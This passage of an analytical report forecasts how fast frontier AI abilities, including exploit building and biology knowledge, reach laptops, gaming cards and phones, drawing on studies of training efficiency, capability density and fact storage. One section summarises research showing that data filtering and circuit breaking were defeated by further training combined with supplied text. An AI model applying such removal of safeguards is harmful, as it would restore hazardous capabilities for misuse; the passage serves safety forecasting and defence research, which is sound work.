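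Better data may help small models more than large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest data and recipe reduced it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, which is less than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can learn almost anything useful.

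In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) also attributes most of the measured gains to data. Byrnes considers nanochat, a model that the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained to match GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about six of the drop in cost, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 a year. Byrnes guesses that better data contributed more to this remaining drop than any other improvement.

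These results suggest that the training efficiency of models trained with little compute has improved by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2 a year since 2019. This is slower than the headline estimates but faster than the factor of 1.3 that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found at 10¹⁶ operations. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did not test better data. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages, so developers can't keep improving their data indefinitely by selecting from it.

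### How far the estimates disagree

The table converts the main estimates to yearly factors. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and one comes from changing a single assumption.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
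| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of open-weight models after hardware, GPQA Diamond, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training compute at 1.3 × 10²² operations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training compute at 10¹⁶ operations, 2012–2023 | 1.3 | Not given |
| Patel and Han | Training compute up to 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
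| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into one. He gives half the weight to the price estimate, because he wants to know how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, and one-sixth to each of three training estimates. One is the 2.7 of Ho and colleagues, and another is a factor of 2.5 for image recognition. The last is only 1.09 a year, the part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that does not depend on scale. Tadepalli averages the natural logarithms of the yearly factors:

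½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) = 0.92

A logarithm of 0.92 corresponds to a factor of 2.5 a year, and his range runs from 1.5 to 7.5.

The lowest estimate is not very comparable to the others because it excludes gains that developers obtained by using more compute. It is most relevant to a future in which training budgets stop growing. Without it, the same weights would give a pooled figure of about 3.0, so including it makes little difference. The weights are a judgment, and the wide range of estimates is more informative than the average.

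Ho's guess of ten is higher partly because he counts post-training, which most of the estimates largely leave out. This omission matters for hazardous capabilities because, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3's new skills came from post-training alone. Ho also notes that estimates can exaggerate progress when they count the compute for training a distilled model but not for training its teacher. He says his guess might change from day to day, so it is weaker evidence than the measured rates.

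A sensible central estimate is that the compute needed for an ability near the frontier falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. The memory needed does not necessarily fall at the same rate.

### Whether AI-assisted research has changed the rate

AI companies now use their own models in research, and Tadepalli notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that this had sped up their work. But the two companies publish different statistics, and faster research doesn't necessarily mean that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls faster. Each improvement also tends to take more effort than the last. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, so some of the help from AI may only offset the added difficulty.

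Older data show little acceleration in algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several cutoff years from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. Their method could have missed a modest change, and their data end in 2023, before AI could do much research.

None of the measured rates in the table uses performance data from 2026. The price series ends in November 2025, and the newest recipe and dataset that Patel and Han tested are from 2025. These estimates therefore can't show whether AI-assisted research has changed the rate in 2026.

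The capabilities of frontier models have grown faster than the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Tadepalli reports that this length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 110 days on a partly new set of tasks. Larger training budgets contribute to this trend, and the estimate Tadepalli uses attributes only 46% of it to better algorithms. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is probably a better explanation than gains that depend on scale. He thinks algorithmic progress may have sped up in recent years, but he doesn't measure a change.

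Whether AI will speed up algorithmic progress depends partly on which kind of improvement matters most. Patel and Han relay an argument from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could easily test improvements to data. A program can filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that produces the best model. Improvements that work only at large scale are harder to find this way because each test needs a large training run. If those improvements matter most, a shortage of compute would limit progress even with unlimited automated researchers.

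A change in the rate of algorithmic progress could move the forecast by years. At a factor of 2.5 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in about two and a half years. If AI assistance doubled the yearly factor to five, the same reduction would take about 17 months. At the factor of 1.57 a year that Patel and Han measured for cheaply trained models, it would take about five years.

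## How far a capability can be packed into fewer parameters

A model's memory needs depend mainly on its parameter count, so the forecast requires an estimate of how fast the smallest model with a given ability shrinks. The best-known estimate, the densing law, is that the number of parameters needed for a given test score halves about every 3.3 months. That is about a 12-fold reduction a year, compared with two- to threefold for training compute. But newer models are hardly better at recalling obscure facts than 2023 models of the same size. A hazardous capability may therefore take longer to fit on a small device if it relies heavily on such facts.

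### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared models of different sizes by calculating how large a standard model would have to be to get the same score. They call this number the effective parameter size. A model's capability density is

density = N̂(S) ÷ N

where N is the model's actual number of parameters, S is its score, and N̂(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach that score. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 does as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

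To estimate N̂, Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters. Models this small do little better than random guessing on hard tests, so the researchers worked in two steps. They first measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on the text of correct worked answers, and fitted a formula for how it falls as parameters and training tokens increase. They then used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. To find N̂ for a given model, they convert its score back into a loss and calculate how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

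They applied the method to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The researchers then fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

ln(density) = A × t + B

The fitted growth rate A was about 0.0073 per day, so density doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 = 95 days. The headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A to 0.007. A later version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. If density doubles every 3.3 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.3), or about 12, each year. The 95-day and 3.5-month estimates give yearly factors of about 14 and 11.

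If density grows this fast, hardware progress adds little to the size of model a chip can run. Xiao and colleagues combined their density trend with computing per dollar that doubles every 2.1 years, and concluded that the effective size of the largest model a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days. If the chip's price-performance did not improve at all, it would double about every 99 days.

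### Why density grows faster than compute efficiency

The number of parameters needed for a given capability can fall twelvefold a year while the training compute falls only threefold. Compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, so a model with one-twelfth of the parameters and one-third of the compute must be trained on four times as many tokens. Developers did train small models on much more data during this period. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3, a little over a year later, on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data.

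Training a model on more data can raise its density without any improvement in method. Under the loss formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same expected loss as an 82-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density is therefore about 10, compared with 1 for the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The longer training run takes 15 times as much compute.

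Developers can't repeat this indefinitely. If the number of tokens grew fourfold every year, 15 trillion would become 960 trillion after three years, far more good text than developers are likely to find. The formula also implies that no amount of similar data would let a model with fewer than about 9 billion parameters match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Getting below that size requires better data or better methods, which improve at a rate closer to the compute estimates.

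The definition of density may also exaggerate its growth. It fixes the reference model's training data at 1 trillion tokens, which limits the score that even a very large reference model can reach. As a real model approaches that limit, a small gain in score produces an enormous increase in its effective size. The reference models are also tiny by current standards. Gemma-2-9B's density of 3 implies an effective size of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model.

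Distillation did not reliably raise density in 2024, so it may not explain the rest of the gap. Xiao and colleagues compared several models that had been distilled or pruned (stripped of the parts of the network that contribute least) with their larger originals. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original, while the small Llama-3.2 models and Gemma-2-2B were less dense. The researchers suspect that developers did not train the small models for long enough after compressing them. Distillation methods have changed since, so this result may no longer hold.

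Some of the growth probably comes from developers training on material that resembles the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues excluded post-trained models for this reason, but they acknowledge that many developers now mix such material into pretraining and that some scores are inflated. A small model trained this way is assigned a large effective size, even though its ability on unfamiliar problems may have barely changed. Forecasters concerned with real attacks should discount the densing law's growth rate to account for this.

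### Recall of obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of Pine AI tested whether the densing law also applies to stored knowledge. The test has 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy question asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*, while harder ones ask when a little-known university opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it has to guess any it didn't learn in training.

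Li analyzed 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

β₁ is the rise in accuracy from a tenfold increase in size, and β₂ is the rise per month among models of the same size. β₁ was 0.149, or about 15 percentage points. If each parameter became twice as effective every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5 a month, which Li gives as 0.0129. The measured β₂ was 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

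A gain of 0.0013 a month raises accuracy as much as making every model 1.27 times as large each year, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.84. The data are therefore consistent with no progress or slow progress, but not with the densing law's yearly factor of 11 or 12.

Li also collected developers' published scores on other tests and estimated the monthly gain at a fixed size:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain per month, in percentage points |
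|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 0.03 |

We would expect this pattern if reasoning improves quickly at a fixed size and recall does not. But the samples are small, with at most 30 models and only 10 for SimpleQA.

Li says that AI agents generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, so the study needed outside checking. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reproduced the first version and found that 131 of the questions (9.4%) were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also found a scoring error that greatly inflated Li's estimates of the size of closed models. But the time trend stayed flat in every check they made, including separate adjustments for each developer and each model family.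 Li's revised version removes 89 flawed questions and still finds no clear trend.

Li says the result falsifies the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence disagree, because Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover factual recall. But Benjamin and Lawrence are also suspicious of the law itself, partly because its reference models are so small and partly because developers could have produced the trend just by using more compute on small models.

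### Bits of fact per parameter

Recall improves slowly because a model needs room for each fact. If a model has to store F unrelated facts, each needing h bits, and can keep c bits in each parameter, then it needs at least

N ≥ F × h ÷ c

parameters. Li estimates that a founding year needs about nine bits, since there are roughly 500 plausible years to choose from and 2⁹ is 512. Better training can bring c closer to its maximum but can't reduce h.

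In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store per parameter by training models on invented biographies. They generated every birth date, university and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Labeling the useful text raised that to half as much.

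*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8, so the figure depends on the model and the training procedure. A reasonable estimate of the most a well-trained model can hold is 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

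The table applies that range to an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and a 16-million-parameter model, which would fill the DRAM packaged with some ESP32-S3 microcontrollers.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Facts at 2 bits per parameter | Facts at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB | 4 GB |
| 16 million | 8 MB | 4 MB | 8 MB |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, or 1.75 GB, is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore, in principle, store a large share of published general knowledge, but it would have to be trained on each fact many times, and it also needs parameters for language and reasoning.

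The smaller model has far less room, about 4 megabytes. Each invented biography takes about 56 bits, including the information that identifies the person, so the model could hold about 570,000 of them. Each biography is only a few short entries, however, and the model would have no capacity left for anything else. If the densing law continued without limit, a 16-million-parameter model would match today's 8-billion-parameter models, which are 500 times larger, in about two and a half years. It might match some of their reasoning, but it could never hold more than a small fraction of the facts they can store.

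Compression may reduce these capacities. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models to eight bits per parameter, the models lost nothing, but at four bits they kept only 0.7 bits of fact per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 0.7 GB of facts and the smaller one 1.4 MB. This loss is much larger than the loss careful four-bit rounding caused in tests of reasoning. However, they used only one rounding method, and they had filled their models close to capacity, so a model with spare room might lose less.

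The limit also applies to mixture-of-experts models. In Li's data, total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters do, which suggests that facts are spread across all the experts. A device that holds only some of the experts would lose some of the knowledge.

### Procedures and facts

Li explains the difference between the two trends by dividing a model's parameters among facts, procedures and language. A procedure is a method that works on many inputs, such as long division or tracing an error through a program. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers would have 810,000 entries, but the method for multiplying them fits on a page. A model that learns the method doesn't need to store the examples, so better training can produce the same skill in fewer parameters. A list of unrelated founding years can't be shortened this way because there is no method for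 working them out.

The division between facts and procedures isn't sharp, because some facts follow from others and many procedures depend on facts. Procedures also need some minimum number of parameters, but researchers have not established that minimum for any hazardous skill. The fast trend therefore shows only that developers have not yet reached the minimum for the skills in common benchmarks.

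The two rates lead to very different forecasts for home devices. A model the size of GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, would have to shrink about 23-fold to reach 32 billion, a size that fits on a top gaming card. That would take 15 months if models shrank 12-fold a year, but 13 years if they shrank 1.27-fold a year, the rate implied by Li's central estimate.

### Cyberattack skills

Building an exploit is mostly a procedure. An AI agent reads the target program, guesses how a flaw behaves, runs a test and revises the guess. The model doesn't need to have memorized the code or the test results, because they are in its context. It does need background knowledge of processors, operating systems and known techniques. This knowledge appears often in public text about programming, and it involves far fewer facts than knowledge of the world's obscure universities and researchers.

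This fits with GLM-5.3, which gained its exploit-building skill without adding parameters, and with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did well in simulated attacks even after Moonshot AI cut hacking data. But both models are far too large for a gaming card, so we can't tell from them how small a model with the skill could be.

A direct test would be to give models of several sizes the same post-training in exploit building and find the size below which they can't do it. Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks include only short programming problems, which are much easier than building an exploit. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to expect the parameter count needed for cyber skills to fall faster than the count needed for factual knowledge, but risky to assume that it falls twelvefold a year.

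Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) claim in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that medium-sized models are best at security tasks. They argue that a large model is so strongly trained on normal input that it corrects the anomalies that reveal an attack. The peak they describe at medium size depends on multiplying a model's knowledge by the share of security information it retains, and they acknowledge that they assumed this product instead of deriving it. Their evidence on performance comes from twelve models, one of which they fitted separately. They tested how well models assess and detect security problems, so the results give no reason to expect medium-sized models to be better attackers.

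### Biology and filtered training data

Biological work depends more on specific facts, such as how particular organisms behave and which laboratory methods work on them. Many of these facts appear in only a few scientific papers. General training text may include them too rarely for a small model to store them, and a developer can also remove them on purpose.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing text related to biological threats from training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a final stage with higher-quality text. For another, they used a small classifier to recheck the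 flagged documents in the final stage and restored those judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not fall.

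The filtered-out knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, the extra training took only about 17 hours on two data-center chips, and a determined user could continue for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time. The WMDP tests and datasets, for example, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

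The filtered models could still use information supplied in their context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes a hazardous topic, blocked such answers. But no safeguard, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

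O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Their models were weak for their size and had not been post-trained as assistants, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a strong model. A model that reasons well might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

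### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't need to store every fact if it can search a collection of documents, a method called retrieval. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text. An ordinary phone can store this and needs to read only a few pages to answer a question. Facts held in the model's weights take less space but occupy fast memory.

Retrieval therefore weakens the argument that the limit on facts per parameter will keep hazardous capabilities off small devices. A model could use its parameters mainly for language and procedures, which need fewer parameters as methods quickly improve, and look up facts in stored documents. The user can download these documents in advance and search them offline, so the system can still run locally.

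O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that only repeats what it finds in documents would add little uplift, because a person could search the same documents without it. They designed their open-book questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could answer them by repeating what the abstract said. A model adds more if it can choose the right documents, identify conflicts between them and adapt their advice to a problem they don't cover, but the experiment did not test these abilities.

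Those tasks also require some knowledge in the weights. A model has to know which terms to search for, and it may misread a specialist paper if it lacks the necessary background. Retrieval also cannot supply tacit laboratory skill. How much a model must know to use a specialist library well is an open question. It matters more for biology than for cyberattacks, because a program can often test immediately whether a step in a cyberattack worked.

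Retrieval helps the smallest devices least, because the retrieved text has to fit in the model's context. A memory card can give a microcontroller gigabytes of text, but Ngo's model has a 96-token context, so the retrieved passage, the question and the answer would together have to fit into about 70 English words.

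## How long frontier performance has taken to reach home hardware

We can also forecast from past lags, without separately estimating how fast models shrink and devices improve. A lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a given kind of model, such as one that fits on a gaming card, reaching the same level. It reflects better training, distillation, larger memory and developers' decisions to publish weights. On general tests, frontier performance has usually reached a top gaming card within about a year and a phone after about two years, but the choice of test can change the measured lag by many months.

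### Gaming cards up to August 2025

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier. It first calculated how large such a model could be, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter (typical of four-bit files), 6.6 gibibytes (GiB) for the key-value cache with 8,000 tokens of context, and 2 GiB for other needs. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, or about 22.4 GiB, which leaves 13.8 GiB for weights, enough for about 27 billion parameters. Epoch set the limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card and at 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it.

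These limits are conservative for short tasks. At one byte per number, even Llama 3.1 70B would need only about 1.3 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens. But some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, and the cache would then take 15 GiB under Epoch's assumptions.

The study compared the best small open models with the best models of any kind on four measures:

- GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, gave an average lag of 7.4 months.
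- MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge and reasoning, gave 7.3 months.
- The Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis gave 6.3 months. It combines several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so it is not independent evidence.
- LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, gave 12.4 months.

For each measure, the researchers fitted a line to each group's record scores over time and took the average time between the lines. On LM Arena, the small models gained 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier, so that lag was shrinking.

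Epoch put the lag at 6 to 12 months but warned that it may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The study left out models that keep some weights in main memory or use fewer than four bits per parameter. Epoch expected that including them would shorten the lag modestly, though these models would run more slowly or produce worse output.

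### One lag worked by hand

Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, a 31-billion-parameter model released on July 29, 2025, scored 71% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. The frontier first passed that score on December 5, 2024, when OpenAI's o1 raised the record to 75% from the 62% set by OpenAI's o1-mini in September. The gap was 236 days, or 7.8 months.

This calculation makes Qwen3 look slightly better than it was, because Qwen3 did not match o1's 75%. The newest record it beat was o1-mini's, which was 10.5 months old.

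The table gives the lag in months for three models that fit on a gaming card, counted from when a frontier model first reached each one's score.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 (July 2025) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 10.7 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 14.8 |

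On LM Arena, Google's Gemma 3 27B was less than five months behind the frontier, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was almost fifteen months behind. On the science questions, gpt-oss-20b was closer to the frontier than Gemma. Users seem to have liked Gemma's answers more than its scientific reasoning would justify. LM Arena scores come from votes on which answer reads better, which are a poor guide to whether a model can build an exploit, so a forecast of hazardous capabilities should give them little weight.

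### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks also wear out, since they stop distinguishing between models once most models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so Epoch can compare two models even if they took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a score of 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

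The index measures general performance on benchmarks. It doesn't measure hazardous skills in particular, and a model with a high ECI can still be weak at a specific task.

### The lag for open models of any size

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to compare the best open-weight models of any size with the best models overall. Since January 2023, the open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch described as around three. The average gap in scores was 7 points. The lag varied a lot, and fell to zero in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

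In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the first five months of the year and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (7 to 11). The lag was longer than the earlier estimate by a month or less, which is well within that estimate's uncertainty.

Both studies counted an open model as having caught up if it was not significantly worse than the closed one. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the 2026 lag would be six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag, since the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that much at 14 points a year. Six months is therefore the better figure for a forecast that requires equal ability.

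Even six months may be too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers put more effort into raising scores on public ones. The index also includes only models with enough public test results, and companies don't always release their best models. For example, Epoch's scores through August 2026 don't include Mythos Preview.

Companies also have a new ability for some time before they release it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If a developer has an ability for four months before the model enters the index, and an open model matches it six months after that, the full lag is ten months. A forecaster has to add this delay when counting from a company's first internal success, but not when counting from a public release.

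Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each era. They divide recent history into eras and measure how long open developers took to match the first leading model of each, which was 8.5 months for o1-preview and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. But there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start each one. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models took six months to match it. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

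Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends heavily on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the first equally good closed model by 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI tested it in five domains and put the lag at about eight months. It scored 149.2 on the ECI, a level first passed by GPT-5 8.5 months earlier.

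Cybersecurity estimates fall between these extremes. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on a cybersecurity version of its index, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building single exploits after about five months. About half a year is a reasonable estimate of how long open developers take to match a frontier cyber skill if model size isn't limited.

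### A newer estimate for gaming cards

Epoch AI had not published a newer study of gaming cards by November 2026, but we can calculate more recent lags from the index scores it published in September 2026. The models in the table have fewer than 40 billion parameters, so they fit within the limit Epoch set for the RTX 5090.

| Model | Released | ECI | Frontier first reached that score | Lag in months |
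|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | September 2024 (o1-preview) | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | December 2024 (o1) | 7.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | December 2024 (o1) | 15.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | April 2025 (o3) | 11.9 |

These figures suggest that the lag grew to about a year, but small differences in score can change the lag by months. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored one point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we treat that as a tie, Phi-4's lag is almost six months. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.2 points above o1-mini, and treating them as tied would raise its lag to 10.7 months. The 90% interval for Qwen 3.6's score runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which corresponds to a lag of 8 to 16 months.

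The Artificial Analysis index gives shorter lags. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B, even without writing out its reasoning, could match the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. In June, GLM-5.2 was level on the same index with GPT-5.4, which was released in March, so Qwen 3.8 27B was at least five months behind the frontier.

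If Qwen 3.8 is as good in practice as its score implies, models that run on gaming cards had almost caught up with the best open models of any size. It may be less capable than its score implies, because developers are most likely to tune small models for benchmarks, and a model of this size can't store as many facts as one almost thirty times larger. A working estimate of the lag for general ability is ten months, with a plausible range of five to sixteen.

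Part of this lag is the time developers need to get an ability that a large open model already has into a smaller one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, was the first open-weight model to reach Qwen 3.6's score, in November 2025. A model that fits on a gaming card followed 5.2 months later. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had come within 0.3 points of that score in July 2025. If we count the two Qwen models as equal, the number of parameters needed for that level fell 6.7-fold in under nine months, which is close to the densing law's rate. This is only one pair of models, and both scores come mostly from public benchmarks.

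### Laptops with 128 GB

Hugging Face's article on laptops covers the best open-weight model that could run on Apple's top MacBook Pro at five tokens per second or more. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from 2024 to 2026, so changes in the score come almost entirely from the models.

| Date | Model | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
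| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The scores jumped twice. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b more than doubled the previous score, a gain the article attributes to the model's fast mixture-of-experts design. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 27B, released within days of each other, raised the score again. The copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash was compressed mostly to about two bits per weight. Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model, scored 46 and takes only 15 GB at four bits per weight.

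The improvement that the series dates to August 2025 probably came earlier. Qwen 2.5 72B still ran on the laptop in March 2025, so the best score did not really fall to 14. The article also leaves out Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a dense reasoning model released that month, which would easily have fitted on the laptop at four bits. On the older version of the index in Epoch's data, QwQ-32B scored 48, almost as high as gpt-oss-20b five months later. Qwen2.5 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, scored only 26. Training models to reason therefore probably explains much of the gain that the article attributes to mixture-of-experts models.

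The article describes the whole rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. But the index has no natural zero, so a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The index was also rescaled twice during these two years, and the scores come from full-precision models rather than the compressed copies that run on the laptop.

On the ECI, gpt-oss-120b was 7.6 months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's July 2026 update of V4 Flash scored 154.4, a score the frontier had reached 7.6 months earlier. If the update is the same size as the April version and still performs well after the same compression, high-memory laptops have stayed about eight months behind the frontier for a year. These laptops cost several thousand dollars, so this lag does not apply to ordinary laptops.

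### A phone model and GPT-4o

In April 2026, the investor Tunguz wrote that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o and ran entirely on a phone, 23 months after GPT-4o's release. He cited several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For HumanEval alone, he charted a 450-fold drop in model size, from 1.8 trillion parameters to 4 billion.

Google DeepMind's model card does not list a HumanEval score for Gemma 4 E4B, but it does include two tests for which Epoch's data have GPT-4o's scores:

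| Test | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Frontier first reached Gemma's score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 58.6% | 49% | September 2024 (o1-mini) | 18.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.4% | 74% | February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 25.1 |

The phone model is clearly better at the science questions and somewhat worse on MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge. This fits with small models' slow progress at recalling facts. Google tested its own model, and Epoch has found that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher than those from outside testers.

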